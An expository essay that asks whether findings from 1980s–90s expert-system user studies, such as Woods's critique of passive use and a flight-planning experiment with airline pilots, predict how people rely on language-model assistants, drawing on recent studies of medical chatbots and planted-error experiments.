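# Whether expert-system user studies predict human reliance on language-model assistants

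## What is being compared, and what would count as a correct prediction?

How people use advice from machines became a practical concern in the 1980s, when companies and hospitals began to try out expert systems, programs that give advice in one narrow field by reasoning from knowledge their builders wrote in. Over the next two decades, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, watched technicians, pilots and laboratory staff use these programs. They reported that people who merely fed the program data did badly, that the program misled users on cases outside what it covered, and that a program helped more when it commented on a person's own answer than when it supplied one.

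Language-model assistants are general-purpose systems built on models trained on large amounts of text. They answer questions and do tasks in ordinary language, and people now take advice from them. Whether findings from expert-system user studies predict how people rely on these assistants depends on how similar the two kinds of system are and how closely the findings must match people's behavior to count as correct predictions.

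### How an expert system worked

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took the word "expert" to imply both competence and narrow specialisation, and attributed much of the programs' success to the narrowness. The knowledge usually took the form of if-then rules. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers, grew from about 750 rules as a prototype to about 3,500. Separate software, called the inference engine, worked out which rules applied to a case. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a look back at the expert-systems boom, treats this separation as a key part of the design.

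In an imaginary expert system for faulty water pumps, one rule is that if the motor hums, the shaft does not turn and the supply voltage is normal, then the bearing has seized, with certainty 0.7. The engine starts from the possible conclusion, a seized bearing, and works backwards to the facts it needs. It has none of them yet, so the program shows the technician three questions, one at a time. She types that the motor hums, the shaft is stuck and the voltage is normal. The screen then shows the diagnosis, the 0.7 and an instruction to replace the bearing. If she types WHY, the program prints the rule.

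Now suppose a piece of plastic has jammed the pump. The motor still hums, the shaft is still stuck and the voltage is still normal, so the system still diagnoses a seized bearing at 0.7. No rule covers plastic, and the technician, who may well have seen it, has nowhere to type it in. This is brittleness, a sharp fall in output quality when a case lies outside what the system was designed or trained to handle. Nothing on the screen shows that the quality has fallen. Bobrow and colleagues noted that the knowledge in such systems often came without any statement of its limits.

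Real sessions ran longer. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, originally had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real 34-year-old patient. The program printed 43 numbered prompts, on topics including chest X-rays and burns, and then recommended two antibiotics with doses. At prompt 35 the user typed WHY, and the program displayed the rule that prompted the question. Under that rule, an infection caught in hospital would be evidence for the bacterium E. coli, with a strength of 0.75. The user could also reject a drug and see the next-best treatment.

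### What a language-model assistant changes

Developers train a language-model assistant instead of writing rules for it. They adjust a very large set of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, then train it further to respond to requests. Senator describes the resulting knowledge as extensive and easy to access, but uncurated and possibly inaccurate, and adds that people can hardly examine the weights that store it.

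Expert systems and language-model assistants differ in what a user can find out about an answer. MYCIN's WHY command printed a rule that the program was actually using. Asking an assistant the same question produces more generated text, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's explanations can be inconsistent and unfaithful.

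Expert systems and language-model assistants also differ in scope. Users of MYCIN knew at least that it dealt with infections, so they would not have asked it about a lease. An assistant answers questions about infections, leases or pumps in much the same tone, so users can't tell from its description or tone where its competence ends.

The assistant has the advantage on input, because the technician can write that there is plastic in the pump. That removes the failure in the example, provided she noticed the plastic and thought it worth mentioning. The assistant's output is harder to deal with, because the expert system gave a diagnosis or a short ranked list, while the assistant gives paragraphs, perhaps with nine sound claims and one bad one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users may adopt some parts of such an answer and reject others, and that influence builds up over several exchanges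 rather than in a single decision.

The tasks in expert-system user studies barely overlap with those people give language-model assistants. Bobrow and colleagues told builders to look for routine problems that would take an expert an hour or two, and to avoid problems that required an understanding of English, common sense or a grasp of human intentions. People now bring assistants the kinds of problems those builders were told to avoid. The old user studies therefore cover a small and fairly well-defined share of the tasks people now give machines, and applying their findings to the rest is extrapolation.

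### Woods's hypothetical consultant

The general argument behind the old warnings predates most of the experiments. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a "hypothetical computer consultant", a machine whose builders had aimed only at solutions that were usually correct. The user starts a session, and the machine controls what data is gathered and then prints a solution. The user may ask for a justification, and then accepts or overrides the solution. Woods left readers to judge how closely this machine matched real products.

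Woods argued that this leaves the person to gather data the machine cannot collect and to filter out its bad solutions. The person in effect becomes an interface between the machine and the world. Designers then worry about how to make data entry easy and how to get users to accept the output. Woods cites a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. A design like this invites passive use, in which a person supplies data and accepts the machine's conclusion without forming their own view.

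Filtering a program's advice can put a person in what Woods called a responsibility/authority double bind. The technician is responsible for the pump repair and formally has the authority to overrule the program, but in practice she can only accept or reject its diagnosis. If she rejects it and the pump fails, she will have to explain why she ignored the expert system. Woods saw two ways out, both bad. She can reject everything the program says, perhaps by looking for reasons to call it unreliable, or she can never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for her. Referral to a human specialist does not normally create this problem, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility.

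His evidence for the double bind came from decision aids that did not use AI and from automated process control, so applying it to expert systems was a prediction. Even MYCIN let its users do somewhat more than accept or reject its advice. Users of a language-model assistant can do more still, including object, add a fact or ask for three alternatives. That probably eases the double bind by giving users more authority, but it doesn't stop an employer from blaming staff for overriding the machine.

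Woods also acknowledged that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. They could work out their own answer and compare the two, but then both parties would be doing the same job, and he doubted that this was the best way to combine them. Filtering also takes expertise, and when a machine does the work, people lose the practice that maintains it.

He proposed instead that designers treat the person and the machine as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and ask whether the pair does better than either could alone. He expected the hypothetical consultant to fail this test because the pair would probably do no better than the machine by itself, and might do worse. One alternative he favoured was critiquing, in which the user works out an answer first and the machine comments on it. He also listed questions that a good adviser should be able to respond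 to, such as what would happen if the user did x, or what side effects x would have. A language-model assistant routinely responds to such questions, so this part of his complaint applies to it much less.

### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects a machine's output, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished the two because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to engage it. A survey of how much people trust an assistant is therefore weak evidence of how they rely on it.

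Overreliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, or handing the machine a task it does badly. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Older papers often use "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same things.

These definitions are based only on results. A technician who inspects the bearing and then accepts a correct diagnosis gets the same score as one who accepts it without looking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes most current research on these grounds, because it cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". The difference between the two technicians matters when the machine is wrong, since only the one who inspected the bearing can catch the error. Experimenters can create such cases with planted errors, which are wrong machine answers inserted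 on purpose to see whether users catch them.

### Measuring how well people filter

Counting accepted errors is not enough, because a user can avoid them all by rejecting everything. Woods suggested in a footnote that researchers model filtering with signal detection theory, a mathematical framework for tasks in which an observer must tell signals from noise. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already applied it to operators who work alongside automated alarms. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, found the theory attractive because it measures accuracy and bias independently and works for people, machines and the two together.

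The idea is that every machine answer gives the user some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions overlap. The user sets a bar and accepts whatever clears it. Discrimination, written d′, is how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones, and the acceptance threshold is the height of the bar, or how much evidence the user needs before accepting. The formula for discrimination is

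$$d' = z(\text{rate of accepting right answers}) - z(\text{rate of accepting wrong answers})$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28.

Suppose a lenient user accepts 90% of the machine's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Her d′ is about 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. (A user who could not tell the answers apart would accept both kinds at the same rate and score 0.) A strict user who accepts 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones has the same d′, since 0 − (−1.28) is also 1.28. The strict user accepts a fifth as many wrong answers, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She demands more evidence before accepting any answer, so she also rejects half of the right ones. The standard measure of this threshold, c, is minus half the sum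 of the two z-values, or about −0.64 for the lenient user and +0.64 for the strict one.

Which of them does better depends on the machine. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, building on work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, give a formula for how often person and machine together reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Let p be the person's accuracy alone, m the machine's, H the rate of accepting right advice and F the rate of accepting wrong advice:

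$$\text{accuracy} = pm + p(1-m)(1-F) + (1-p)mH$$

The formula assumes that the two err independently and that the person reconsiders only when they disagree. With the acceptance rates above, it gives:

| | Person 60% accurate alone, machine 90% | Person 90% accurate alone, machine 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient user | 89% | 77% |
| Strict user | 77% | 89% |

None of these pairs beats its better member, who would have scored 90% alone. In the left-hand column, even the best possible threshold would raise the pair's score only to about 91%. So fairly ordinary limits on discrimination are enough to support Woods's pessimism about joint performance, even if users are neither lazy nor gullible.

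Berger and colleagues also measured what people did, in ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments. When people disagreed with the machine's advice, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, so underreliance was the bigger problem. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of only about 0.43 and a strict threshold for accepting advice, with c at about +0.63. Most of the advisers were narrow classifiers, such as a program that sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, so their scope was closer to that of expert systems than assistants. In the dataset on news headlines, though, the advice came from ChatGPT.

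Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, define overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. (They are developing a commercial test of AI skill. They also label a caught error as the "hit", which leaves d′ the same and reverses the sign of c.) By their formula, if the machine is right nine times in ten, the lenient user's threshold is ideal when accepting a wrong answer is about four times as bad as rejecting a right one. The strict user's threshold is ideal when it is about twenty times as bad. Both users still accept some wrong answers, and each of those counts as overreliance under the ordinary definition. If a study reports only how many errors its users accepted, readers can't tell whether those users discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers or had a lenient threshold. The difference matters for remedies because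 a warning that only makes people more suspicious will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, without improving discrimination.

The theory fits assistants imperfectly because its classical form sorts answers into right and wrong and responses into yes and no. Researchers therefore have to split long answers into separate claims or stick to questions with a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly used single-answer questions, in which people judged whether factual statements were true or false.

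### Four grades of prediction

Researchers disagree about what the differences between expert systems and language-model assistants imply for reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance becomes a more pressing concern as machines improve, because the remaining errors look more convincing and are harder to detect. The opposing view is that people have few chances to overrely on a machine that seldom errs, and that a conversational assistant with broad knowledge is too unlike Woods's consultant for the old lessons to apply.

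"The old findings still hold" can mean at least four things, which vary considerably in strength. The weakest is that an effect has the same direction. If technicians who passively fed data to an expert system got worse results than those who took an active part, then passive users of an assistant should also get worse results than active ones. This prediction fails only if passive users do as well or better. Knowing the direction is useful, but a guess would be right about half the time.

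A stronger prediction also gets the cause right. In the pump example, the passive user fails because the program has no place for the fact that matters. If passive users of an assistant do worse because they never read to the end of the answer, the prediction is right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its cause. Similarly, a flight-planning program led pilots towards poor plans, and people may accept an assistant's bad answers just as often but for other reasons. Knowing the cause lets us predict which new cases should show the effect.

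Predicting the size of an effect is harder still. An effect that doubled the error rate in one laboratory task might be trivial in everyday use of an assistant, or much larger. A fair comparison needs a common measure such as d′, which does not change merely because one group of users is more suspicious than another, but many studies report too little data to calculate it.

The most demanding prediction is that a remedy from the expert-system studies still works. Blood-bank staff did better when a program criticised their own answers. If that lesson carries over, people who answer first and then get an assistant's criticism should do better than people who simply get its answer. This is demanding because the remedy has to improve results with today's machines and users, and just taking the assistant's answer may be far more accurate than any alternative the expert-system researchers could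 test against. The ranking of predictions by difficulty is rough, though, since a remedy can succeed for a reason nobody proposed.

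## Do people who mainly feed the machine data get worse results?

The claim that passive users do worse goes back to *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987), a study of technicians using an expert system to find faults in equipment. Woods returned to the study in *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). In the session described there, the user supplied data and the program controlled the diagnosis, much as with the hypothetical consultant of 1985. A user who wanted to think about the problem had to do so separately, because those thoughts played no part in the dialogue.

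By their account, this arrangement was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". These factors were new situations, special local conditions, bugs in the program and mistakes in carrying out its instructions. Someone has to notice such problems and recover from them, and the program could do neither.

Woods and his co-authors gave no scores in 1994 and didn't report separate results for passive and active technicians. Their account is therefore better evidence that the arrangement between technician and machine broke down when cases didn't go as expected than that passive technicians did worse than active ones. It doesn't show whether passive technicians failed slightly more often or several times as often.

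### Why passive use might cause failures

The proposed cause is that a passive user has no independent understanding of the problem. In the water-pump example, suppose the technician misreads her meter and types that the supply voltage is low. The rule about the seized bearing no longer applies, so the program moves on to questions about fuses and wiring. If she has already tried to turn the shaft and thinks something is blocking it, these questions will seem odd, and she may go back and check the meter. If she is only answering questions, she has no idea of her own about the fault to compare them with. She will inspect the fuses as prompted, and when the program reaches a dead end, she won't know which of her answers to doubt.

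The same applies when the program omits a question it should include. Only a user with her own idea of what stops a pump will notice that there was no question about whether something was caught in the pump.

The double bind Woods described also gives technicians a reason to stay passive, because forming an independent view takes effort and exposes them to blame.

Some evidence for the proposed cause comes from an experiment on written instructions by Smith and Goodman (1984), which Woods and colleagues cite. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with a bare list of steps than with text that also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. The experiment did not involve an expert system, but it suggests that people make fewer errors carrying out a task when they understand it.

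Being active gives users a chance to notice that something is wrong, but fixing it takes further skill. In simulated and real accidents, some nuclear power plant operators working from paper procedures kept following the steps after circumstances had changed. Others understood the problem well enough to see that the steps no longer fitted, but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect.

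### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested something similar with language-model assistants. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that led to their choice.

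Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

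The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in chats with users | Model alone chose the right action |
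|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which probably puts its success rate between 40% and 50%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

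In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues concluded that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support that for naming conditions, but they show no clear advantage either way for deciding what to do, which matters more to a sick person.

### Where the right answers got lost

A relevant condition could go missing because the model never mentioned it, perhaps for lack of information from the user, or because the model mentioned it and the user left it off the final list. Judging roughly from the table, the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models' average fell from 94.9% when they worked alone to about 69% in conversation, a loss of 26 percentage points. It then fell to under 34.5% in users' final answers, a further loss of at least 34 points.

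Users ended up with a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models mentioned one. If users had described their cases perfectly and that ratio had stayed the same, they would have ended up with a relevant condition in about 48% of cases, close to the control group's rate. If they had described their cases just as badly but kept every relevant condition the model mentioned, they would have reached about 69%. These estimates are crude, because a model given a fuller description might also have presented the right condition more prominently.

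Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in seven of these chats, but apparently never did in the other nine. They had this information, since the scenarios were detailed enough for a model working alone to succeed. Several users mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

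The users who left out correct suggestions had a different problem. In signal-detection terms, it seems to have been mainly poor discrimination, meaning trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, rather than a strict acceptance threshold. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. If users had simply been hard to convince, the few conditions they did accept should have been right much more often.

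The models made that job harder. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other chats, the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Another model's answer focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Even an attentive person without medical training has little chance of reliably sorting the correct answers from the wrong ones.

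Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, so the assistants could give much more useful help through a chat than people got from them. But the simulated patients' scores on naming conditions were unrelated to how well real people did across scenarios, so they are a poor guide to what a more careful human user would achieve.

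### Is this the old failure?

The study by Bean and colleagues supports this only in part. People working with the machine did much worse than the machine alone, as Woods expected might happen. But Bean and colleagues didn't sort participants into passive and active users, so the study can't directly confirm that passive users do worse.

Expert systems also divided the work differently. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) contrasted traditional expert systems with cooperative ones, in which user and machine share the problem solving and communicate much more richly. A chat assistant looks a lot like the cooperative kind, but its user has to decide what information matters, which the expert system used to do. Someone with a severe headache, for example, may not know to mention a stiff neck.

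In both arrangements, the machine can end up with incomplete information. The technician in the pump example may know about the plastic but have nowhere to type it. The patient can type anything but may leave out the stiff neck because they don't know it is important. The old explanation, that the user lacks an independent picture of the problem, partly applies to the patient too. Without such a picture, it is hard to choose which symptoms to report or which of two or three suggested conditions to take seriously.

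Forming one's own view of the problem can also do harm, though. The user who asks about stress has a hypothesis, which counts as active use under the old definition, but the question may steer the model away from the right answer. The technicians at least had some training in the kind of equipment they were repairing, whereas members of the public with a medical problem may do worse starting from their own view than from none.

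Active use can also look like carelessness in the data. One participant appears to have deliberately held back information, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. That is a sensible way to check an adviser, but anyone counting incomplete first messages would class it as a failure to supply data.

A participant who pasted the whole scenario into the chat, asked the two questions and copied out the reply would have used the model almost exactly as the researchers did when they tested it alone. She could have expected to name a relevant condition about 95% of the time and choose the right action about 56% of the time, both well above what participants achieved. By this measure, many participants would have done better if they had fed the machine more data and accepted more of its conclusions, which counts against the old warning.

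There are reasons not to treat that as general advice. Scoring required only that a list contain at least one relevant condition, so copying a long list carried little penalty. Real patients don't have a tidy description written by three doctors to paste in. The passive user would still have chosen the wrong course of action in over 40% of cases, with no view of her own that might alert her to the mistake. Still, a good deal of the failure in this study was underreliance, while the warning about passive users was mostly about people who went along with the machine. The old work predicted a disappointing joint result and part of its cause, but it would have been a misleading guide to what these participants should have done differently.

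### Would it help if the model asked more questions?

Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues expect assistants that deal with patients to need similar interviewing skills. Their experiment offers only indirect evidence for this because it didn't vary how many questions the models asked. In the seven chats where users added symptoms later, some users did so because the model had asked and others on their own initiative, so questions can sometimes bring out missing facts.

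By the rough calculation above, complete information alone would have brought users only to about the control group's level. More questions would help most if they also let the model narrow its suggestions from two or three conditions to one likely condition. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

A model that asks all the questions would also partly return users to the role of supplying data. Woods cited research by Alty and Coombs, which found that human advisers tended to control the consultations that were unsatisfactory. These advisers asked for specific information, thought it over and offered a solution with little feedback about how they had reached it. An assistant that asked about a fixed list of symptoms and then gave a diagnosis would repeat their mistake.

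A language-model assistant could ask more questions without limiting the user to entering data, although whether it would do so in practice depends on its design. It can ask an open question, such as whether the patient has noticed anything else unusual, and use an answer that nobody planned for. Woods and colleagues described filling gaps and repairing misunderstandings as basic skills in human conversation, and traditional expert systems could do very little of either. In some of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read, users steered the model away from a mistake.

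The models in this study date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better. On their own, the models already scored about 95% at naming conditions, so any large gain for users there would have to come from better conversations. Greater medical competence could make more of a difference in choosing a course of action.

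### What passive and active use look like in a chat

The researchers behind *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked more directly at how people work with an assistant. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them an assistant based on GPT-4, into which they had planted errors. They also instructed it to defend those errors if anyone objected. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, or for each round of the first one:

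- **Survival ranking:** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without it. The assistant gave a plausible but wrong ranking.
- **Article summary:** They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The assistant's version contained 11 altered facts, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the original had particulates.
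- **Trip planning:** They planned a visit to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors that included wrong admission prices and places that were somewhere else.

For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that survived in the participant's final work. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse a participant did with the assistant than without it. Software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and divided each session into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. It then grouped similar stretches, and the researchers checked which groups came from people with high or low overreliance. Of the 154 groups, 18 were clearly associated with one or the other.

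In the summary and trip tasks, some participants spent time near the start reading the task page without consulting the assistant. This occurred among people with low overreliance and never in the high-overreliance groups, which fits the 1987 explanation well. One of these participants reported having "an idea in mind" before modifying the assistant's text, and another had made a rough outline. They had thought about the problem first, so they had something to compare the assistant's answers with.

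In the ranking task, participants with high overreliance acted almost literally as an interface between the assistant and the task page. They looked at the assistant's answer, clicked one item on the task page and went back for the next, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low overreliance read the answer and then ranked a series of items by themselves. One of them relied on the assistant quite heavily, but for facts rather than the final answer. This person asked what conditions were like on the moon and how each item might be useful, then used the replies to make a ranking.

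People with high overreliance also edited differently. When planning the trip, they usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs at once. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes changed the text afterwards. In the summary task, the high-overreliance group scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while the low-overreliance group made small corrections to particular words and sentences.

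A fifth pattern complicates the story. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed questions to the assistant, some of them quite good, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed that something might be wrong, which is just what the passive user supposedly can't do. But they took their doubts to the machine that had made the mistake, and it defended itself. One participant said that it "convinced me". This behaviour appeared only in high-overreliance groups. In this setting, forming an independent view helped little unless the person also checked it against something other than the assistant. (A real assistant will sometimes admit a mistake when challenged, so the instruction to defend every error probably made such questions look less useful than they are.)

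These results are the opposite of those in the medical study, where copying the assistant's answer would have improved most people's scores. The difference is largely due to experimental design. Bean and colleagues used models that usually knew a relevant condition, while this experiment deliberately had the assistant make errors and counted how many got through, so passive users were bound to do badly. The experiment can show how people who avoid errors behave, and their behavior fairly closely resembles the old account of active technicians.

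The study is weaker evidence that reading the task first causes people to catch errors, because participants chose whether to do so, and those who did may have been more motivated or better at the task to begin with. Some groups were also very small, with only seven participants in the one that kept switching windows during the ranking task. An experiment that randomly assigned half its participants to write down their own ideas before opening the chat would test the cause much better.

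The scoring in the summary and trip tasks counted only the planted errors that participants left in, so it also can't show whether the careful participants were better at telling errors from correct content or just more willing to reject both.

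## What do users do when the machine gives a bad answer?

An experiment on how well people tell good advice from bad needs to include both, and preferably a comparison group that gets no advice. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment of this kind with 30 airline pilots. Each pilot worked through the same four cases with one of three randomly assigned versions of a flight-planning program, which gave different amounts of help. The program's suggestion was poor in one case.

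The program searched a map for the shortest permitted route, whereas a typical expert system would have applied if-then rules about flying. But it was brittle in much the same way, because it planned as if the weather forecast were certain to be right. That assumption is usually harmless but occasionally dangerous.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Pilots change their routes after take-off for reasons such as storms, closed runways and sick passengers. A new route has to pass through a chain of navigational fixes, which are named points on the map, and there are a very large number of possible chains. The program displayed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its planned route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen listed the altitude, turbulence and remaining fuel for each leg of the flight. Pilots could compare up to four routes.

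Ten pilots used each version. Those in the sketching group drew their own routes by clicking on one fix after another, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. Pilots in the constraints group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic group had both tools, but the computer also suggested a route, unprompted, at the start of each case. It looked for one with no turbulence or rain. The experimenters told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

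The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the program, then worked through the cases while thinking aloud. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and their experience with flying or computers.

### When the suggestion was good

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over lay across the path of a flight from Portland to Northbrook. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and nine of the ten in the automatic group took the exact northern route the computer suggested. Only two of the ten in the sketching group drew that route, while six drew one that stayed further from the storms.

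The recordings suggest why. Pilots sketching a northern route reached a fix where they had to choose between continuing east and turning south towards the destination. To choose, they zoomed in, and the enlarged map showed how close the southward leg came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than expected. But of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 looked at its suggestion only on the national map, where it seemed to clear the storm comfortably.

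Layton and colleagues thought all these northern routes were reasonable, so following the computer did no harm. They admitted that they had not foreseen the difference. They knew in general that a suggestion might distract pilots from the uncertainty of a forecast, but they made roughly the same mistake as the pilots by not noticing that the forecast mattered in this case.

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a storm on either side. The southern side looked attractive because the storm was smaller there, but it had strong headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, compared with one in the constraints group and none in the automatic group. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group never displayed the winds on the map, so they didn't realise the headwinds were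 there. The computer suggested the shortest route within the limits on turbulence and rain. That route went north, so pilots who followed it avoided the headwinds whether or not they had checked for them.

The fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no clearly right answer. Pilots could pass north of an isolated storm, but the storm was drifting that way. Passing south took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern side, which the computer had suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A third of all the pilots chose the southern side, apparently because they considered the added safety worth the extra time and fuel.

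### When the suggestion was poor

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Layton and colleagues built it from real weather data and chose it because the program handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, the program routed the aircraft east, between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged and closed the gap. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the program produced a western route that the researchers considered better.

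| | Chose the poor eastern route | Planned more than one class of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching group | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints group | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic group | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

(A "class" here means a general direction, such as passing east or west of the worst weather, as opposed to small variations on one path.)

More pilots chose the poor route when the computer did more of the planning, as critics of such systems would have expected. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design led "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of plan, which means four pilots instead of one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.30 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits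 small samples).

Layton and colleagues reported significance tests for pilots' route choices in the first two cases but not in this one. The chi-square test they used elsewhere gives a p-value of about 0.30 for all three groups here. They would have needed roughly 32 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%.

The evidence that the computer helped in the second case isn't much firmer. The researchers reported a p-value below 0.044 across the three groups, but a chi-square test is unreliable with numbers this small. Fisher's test comparing the four pilots who went south in the sketching group with none in the automatic group gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence of an influence is much better in the first case, where nine of ten pilots took the computer's route when they saw it at the start and only two of ten drew it themselves (p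 of about 0.005). So the experiment is fairly convincing evidence that pilots tend to follow a computer's suggestion, but only weak evidence that they follow a poor one.

One pilot in the sketching group made a bad choice other than the eastern route. He went all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route required, but the table doesn't count his plan as a failure. Also, everyone did the cases in the same order, so pilots in the automatic group had just seen two good suggestions when the poor one appeared. That may have made them more willing to accept it.

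The automatic group weren't especially gullible either. Nine of the ten pilots accepted the good suggestion in the first case. Four accepted the poor route suggested in the third, while the other six rejected it even though the computer seemed capable. Those rates imply a discrimination score, d′, of about 1.5 and a fairly lenient threshold for accepting suggestions, with c at about −0.5. The pooled data from Berger and colleagues implied a d′ of only about 0.43. The estimate for the pilots is extremely rough because it relies on ten people and one suggestion of each kind.

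### Why considering alternatives was not enough

Layton and colleagues rejected the obvious explanation that the other four trusted the computer and didn't think. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group planned more than one class of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. They heeded the old warnings against passive use, but still chose the poor route more often than the other groups did.

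One pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's eastern route with the original plan, then sketched a western alternative. He rejected it because the display forecast moderate turbulence over its last third. He knew of no other option, so he went back to the computer's suggestion. Several pilots in this group similarly dismissed the western route because of a single fault and accepted the eastern one by default. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

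A pilot in the constraints group dealt with the same problem more successfully. He asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or rain, received the eastern suggestion and then sketched a western route. When he found turbulence on one leg, he raised that leg's altitude. He also spent a long time studying how the weather was developing before he chose the western route, knowing he might have to change it later.

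The technician with the water pump could make the same mistake as the pilots who accepted the eastern route by default. The program tells her that the bearing has seized. She wonders whether something is caught in the pump, but the inlet looks clean, so she drops the idea and orders a new bearing. She tested her own idea but never tested the program's diagnosis, for instance by checking whether the bearing was hot.

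The pilots formed their own view but examined it more critically than the computer's, so passive use is a less likely explanation for their bad choices. Telling such users to "stay involved" is unlikely to help much, because they are already involved.

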